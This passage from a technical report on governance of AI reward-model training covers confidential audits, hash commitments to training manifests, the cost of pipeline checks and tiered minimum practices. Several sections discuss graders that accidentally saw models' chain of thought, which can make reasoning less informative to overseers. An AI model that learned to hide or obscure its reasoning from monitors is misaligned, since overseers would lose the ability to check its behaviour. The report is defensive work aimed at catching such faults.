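Developers can have private records checked through a confidential audit, in which outsiders examine the material and publish only their conclusions. For example, OpenAI could have told Redwood Research how much reinforcement learning it had done, and Redwood's reviewer could have reported whether this changed his estimate without revealing the figure.

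Such access can reveal faults, as it did in METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI. But the public has to trust the auditors, and the developer usually chooses and pays them. Restrictions on copying also make the work hard to check, because a second auditor can't repeat an analysis if the first had to leave all the data behind. A reasonable compromise is to keep the data on the developer's computers but let the auditor choose which episodes to examine and save the analysis code for the next auditor.

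A company can publish a hash to show that it hasn't rewritten its records. Suppose the customer-service company wants to prove to a client which rubric it chose for policy A, without revealing the weights in its reward. Before training, it adds a different random string to each line of the manifest and hashes each line. It then hashes the list of those hashes and publishes the final hash. Later it gives the client the rubric's line, that line's random string and the hashes of the other lines. The client recomputes the final hash, and if it matches the published one, the rubric was in the manifest before training.

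The random strings are necessary because some lines have few possible values. Without them, anyone who saw the hash of "weight: 0.6" could hash all 101 weights from 0.00 to 1.00 and find the one that matches. A digital signature would also prove who published the hash. Neither the hash nor the signature proves that the company trained with this manifest, so an auditor still has to rescore a sample of logged episodes.

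Summaries can protect a sensitive number by making it less precise. The European form already does this for training computation, which the AI Office can request to two significant digits, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and national authorities can request only as an order of magnitude. OpenAI did something similar when it compared its experiments with the released models without giving sample counts for either, and the reviewer found the comparison useful.

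He also proposed a summary statistic that would not reveal the scale of training. It is the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. For rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, an average difference of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would give 0.8%. But this ratio could miss an effect confined to a few episodes. If access to the reasoning lowered the reward by a full standard deviation in one episode in 1,000 and had no effect on the others, the ratio would be only 0.1%. The developer should therefore also publish how often the two rewards differed greatly, and let an auditor read those episodes.

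## What the practices cost and what they prevent

Every log, test and audit takes staff time or computing power that a team could have used to improve its model. Developers publish very little about what they spend on these practices and even less about what the practices save them. Most of the available figures come from small projects, outsiders' guesses and surveys of ordinary software teams.

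### Staff time

Writing a model card is fairly quick. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues' analysis of 32,111 model cards, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards were about 600 words long and took 40 minutes each on average. Measuring something new for a card takes much longer. If three raters each judge 400 pairs at two minutes a pair to measure a length bias, they need 40 hours in total.

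The best available estimate of the time needed to check the training pipeline comes from an outside group, Redwood Research. It thinks Anthropic could have noticed in a few person-hours that its graders had access to the chain of thought when the error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also thinks a process to catch training environments with this error fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood's writers say they "wildly speculate" about what happened inside Anthropic, and they don't break the estimate down into tasks.

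Later events suggest the estimate was too low. Anthropic spent about a month repairing its environments and more than once found new leaks after thinking it had fixed almost all of them. But the repairs also dealt with many other faults, so that month isn't a fair measure of how long one check should take.

Nobody seems to have published how much work it takes to keep tests and documents up to date. It can easily be more than the work of building them. If three raters each judge 300 anchor pairs every month, at two minutes a pair, together they spend 360 hours a year on this test alone.

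### Computing, storage and delay

Verma gives unusually detailed figures for small runs. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics took about 28 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Comparing two rewards with five seeds each would take ten such runs, or about 280 processor-hours. He advises teams to add 20–30% to the budget for failed runs, because the first one to three runs usually fail.

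Testing during training can take longer than people expect. For one search agent, a full test took 68 minutes and a training step took about 50 seconds, so testing every 100 steps would add 82% to the running time, and every 500 steps 16%. Saving a large checkpoint to network storage can take another 20 minutes or more, so Verma saves to a local disk first.

Text logs need little storage compared with checkpoints. If a run has a million episodes and each log entry takes 100 kilobytes, the full log takes 100 gigabytes. The weights of a policy with 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To resume training exactly, a team also has to save the optimiser's state (running averages that guide each update), which with common settings brings one checkpoint to about 98 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole run's log. No frontier developer appears to publish its storage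 costs.

Delay is the hardest drawback to measure. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has quantified the work it lost during its pauses in 2026.

### How good the evidence for the benefits is

The evidence for faster diagnosis comes from incidents. Verma used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. When he later ran the same two models on a newer version of the serving software, the acceptance rate fell from 28% to 0.05% without any error message. He couldn't tell whether the update alone was responsible, because he hadn't kept the original launch command. In another case, his files were labeled with a 4-bit number format that his hardware didn't support, and the run had used a different one.

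Verma writes that a manifest turns "a multi-day mystery into a one-line diff", meaning a comparison that shows the one changed line. This is plausible, but he didn't measure how long diagnosis takes with and without a manifest. Speed matters because other work continues while a team looks for the cause. GPT-5.5, for example, had begun training before OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit.

The evidence on avoided retraining consists of incidents and a small experiment. Anthropic lost only three days of Mythos Preview's training to an unwanted habit because it had saved a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. In the experiment, a single run of Verma's 16-bit model beat a 4-bit version, which needs less memory, by 6.7 percentage points on a hard mathematics test. Over four seeds, the 4-bit version averaged 52.5% and the 16-bit version 50.0%, a difference well within chance on a test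 of 30 questions. Repeating the run could therefore keep a team from paying for memory it doesn't need.

Verma also recommends testing the starting model on the training tasks before a run, because the policy learns little when rewards barely vary. In his experience, reinforcement learning helps when the starting model solves roughly 20–80% of the tasks. This range is a rule of thumb based on a few datasets, but one evaluation takes far less computing than a wasted run.

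Experiments show that reusing a reward model with a different policy can fail, but the claim that documentation makes reuse safer is still only an argument. Studies of documentation have measured popularity rather than safety. *What's documented in AI?* compared weekly downloads for three weeks before and after new model cards appeared, with similar undocumented models as a control group. This can show whether cards attract users, but not whether they help users avoid mistakes.

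*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) offers weaker evidence. The researchers trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank, from 0 to 1, using the text of its card. When they deleted the section on usage, the predicted rank fell by 0.0185. They didn't change any real cards, and suggest a randomised trial.

The evidence that these practices help developers make credible claims to outsiders comes mostly from one case, OpenAI's investigation of its own chain-of-thought leak. OpenAI could scan earlier training runs because it had kept records of them, and Redwood Research's reviewer found the results largely reassuring. The case shows that good records can persuade a well-informed outsider who is willing to extend some trust, but not that they would persuade a hostile one.

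### What studies of software teams add

No study seems to have measured how these practices affect teams that train reward models, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary software development. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from Google's research programme on software teams, draws on a 2019 survey. Teams that needed approval from a senior manager or an outside board delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. Slow approval also led teams to release bigger batches of changes, which failed more often. The guide recommends review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests.

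*Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post from Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which found much the same in surveys from 2014 to 2017. The post adds that companies sometimes set up approval boards after a series of failed releases. Teams with boards may therefore have had worse problems to begin with, which could hide a real benefit in a survey.

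These results apply only partly to alignment training. In the surveys, an outside board usually means people from elsewhere in the same company, so the surveys don't cover independent auditors. A software team can often restore the previous program within hours, but a policy keeps what a faulty reward taught it, so checking before a change is more valuable in alignment training. The warning about big batches of changes applies better, since the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was such a batch.

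It is also unclear how much review reduces faults. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises studies in which code had fewer faults after release when more people took part in its review and the reviewers knew the project. But *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data behind one influential result from the Qt software project and repeated the analysis on Google Chrome. Its statistical models fitted the faults just as well or better without any information about review.

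The strongest predictors were a component's size, its authorship and its earlier faults. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier faults, which may explain why poor review and new faults seemed to be correlated. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the comparison is between more and less thorough reviews and doesn't show what would happen without any. A team that trains reward models could still use the finding about earlier faults by giving extra checks to environments that have failed before.

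DORA's *Documentation quality* reports that version control was associated with a 278% improvement in organisational performance for teams with above-average documentation, and a 27% improvement for other teams. For frequently merging everyone's work into a single shared version, the figures are 1,525% and 36%. These figures are hard to believe, and teams are unlikely to see such gains from writing documents. The data come from a 2022 survey, and well-run teams may simply document better.

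The need for checks may be growing. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) finds that AI tools now help teams deliver more software but still make delivery less stable. Teams that use language models to write graders and environments may face the same trade-off.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs 80 hours, roughly the couple of person-weeks in Redwood's estimate. There is a 5% chance that a training run has a serious defect, and the check catches 90% of such defects. The chance that it catches one in a given run is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so it pays for itself if

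0.045 × cost of the defect > 80 hours.

The check is therefore worthwhile only if finding the defect late adds more than about 1,780 hours of work. If the defect takes 2,000 hours to deal with after training but 300 hours before, the check saves 1,700 hours, which is slightly too little to justify it.

Rarer defects make the check harder to justify, and reuse makes it easier. If every use after the first takes 4 hours, n uses cost 80 + 4 × (n − 1) hours. The table shows how much a defect has to cost for the check to pay:

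| Chance of a serious defect per run | One use | 10 uses | 50 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,780 hours | 258 hours | 123 hours |
| 1% | 8,890 hours | 1,290 hours | 613 hours |
| 0.1% | 88,900 hours | 12,900 hours | 6,130 hours |

For a student who plans one run and expects a 1% chance of a defect, building the check is worthwhile only if a defect would put more than four years of work at risk. For a developer with 50 runs, that threshold drops to about 15 weeks of one person's time. At a 1% chance of a defect, it can't fall below 4 / 0.009 = 444 hours however often the developer reuses the check, so a large developer gains more by reducing the time each use takes than by reducing the time spent building the check.

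False alarms also add work. If one use in ten raises a false alarm that takes 20 hours to dismiss, 50 uses require another 100 hours, and the threshold at 0.1% rises from 6,130 to 8,360 hours.

The calculation should also include wasted computing. If a processor-hour costs $3 and a staff hour $100, a defect that wastes 60,000 processor-hours costs as much as 1,800 staff hours, enough to justify a single use at 5%. Harm to users is much harder to convert into hours, so the calculation understates the value of checks that protect people.

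The chance of a defect is usually the least certain input. During its freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults. Many of these faults may have been minor, but a 5% chance of a serious defect seems plausible for a run that uses hundreds of environments.

### Objections to more process

A team can fill in every field of a model card without checking anything. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 40% of the 55,280 models counted on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a card with any text in it. Laufer and colleagues' 2025 survey found a higher share, but many of the cards were short. Peng and colleagues cite research that such documents often lack a clear purpose and that their writers often have no incentive to write them well. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study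 of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in deploying machine learning systems.

It is best to write less documentation and test a larger share of it. Each claim about the reward model's behaviour can link to a test that readers can rerun. If a documentation field hasn't influenced any decision for a year, the team should consider deleting it.

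Passing an audit can also make a team too confident. If the chance of a serious defect is 5% and the audit detects 90% of them, a pass lowers the chance to 0.005 / 0.955 = 0.5%. But if the audit looks for only half of all serious defects, its overall detection rate is 45%, and the chance after a pass is still 2.8%. A team that believes the lower figure may skip other tests it needs.

Redwood Research's reviewer warns against concentrating too much on accidental grading of the chain of thought, because training on answers or on earlier models' outputs can also make reasoning less informative. Even a perfect test for accidental grading would miss both problems, so a pass could give false confidence. Auditors can reduce this risk by listing what they didn't test beside the result, though busy readers may still notice only the pass.

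Approval rules can delay the repair of a known fault. *Accelerate*, as quoted by Octopus Deploy, reports that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower restoration of service. DORA advises making the normal procedure fast enough for emergencies and warns against treating all changes alike.

It makes sense to have different rules for withdrawing a reward and replacing it. One engineer on duty could be allowed to stop a run or return to an approved version immediately, with a review the next day. A newly written reward should still go through its tests, because a hurried correction can introduce a new bias. Stopping a run is also expensive, so this rule works only if the engineer won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm.

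These practices take a larger share of a small team's time because much of the work is the same for a team of any size. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, an 80-hour check takes 2.2% of a two-person team's annual hours but only 0.02% of a 200-person team's. Shared tools reduce the work, although a team may have to adapt them to its own reward model. Small teams can also skip checks for faults they couldn't have, such as mix-ups between environments when they use only one. The case for doing less is weaker when a small team's model reaches many people, since its users face the same risks as anyone else's.

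### A minimum for each kind of team

In this proposed scheme, an open release adds to the minimum for a student project, and a frontier laboratory adds to both.

| Who | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Student project | An automatically saved manifest, including the launch command | It takes almost no effort, and nobody may be able to reconstruct it later |
| | Reading 36 randomly chosen grader inputs | This gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 8% of episodes |
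| | Testing the starting model on the tasks | It can prevent a run from which the policy would learn nothing |
| | Giving the number of seeds beside each result | A small difference from one run may be chance |
| Open release | Hashes and permanent copies of every version | Users need to know which version they have, and the developer can't recall copies |
| | A card with tested policies, measured biases and unsuitable uses | Strangers can't ask the team what it knows |
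| | A fixed set of comparisons, rerun for every version | Users may switch versions without testing them |
| | An address for reporting faults and a public list of known ones | Users will try policies and tasks that the developer didn't |
| Frontier laboratory | Automatic checks of every environment before each run | Many groups can introduce faults, and frequent reuse makes the checks cheap |
| | Lineage from every reward to the policies and data it influenced | Later models can inherit a fault after the reward is gone |
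| | A reviewer who can block a change, and a rehearsed rollback | Commercial pressure favours release, and a fault can reach millions of people in a day |
| | Regular outside audits with access to logs | The public can't check the company's claims, and an error could do serious harm |

The student's minimum should take about a day. Reading the 36 inputs takes a little over an hour at two minutes each, and a short script can save the manifest.

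A team should choose its tier first by the harm its model could do, and then by the size of the team. A two-person team that releases a reward model for training medical assistants should add an outside review by clinicians, even though it lacks the resources for a frontier laboratory's full process.
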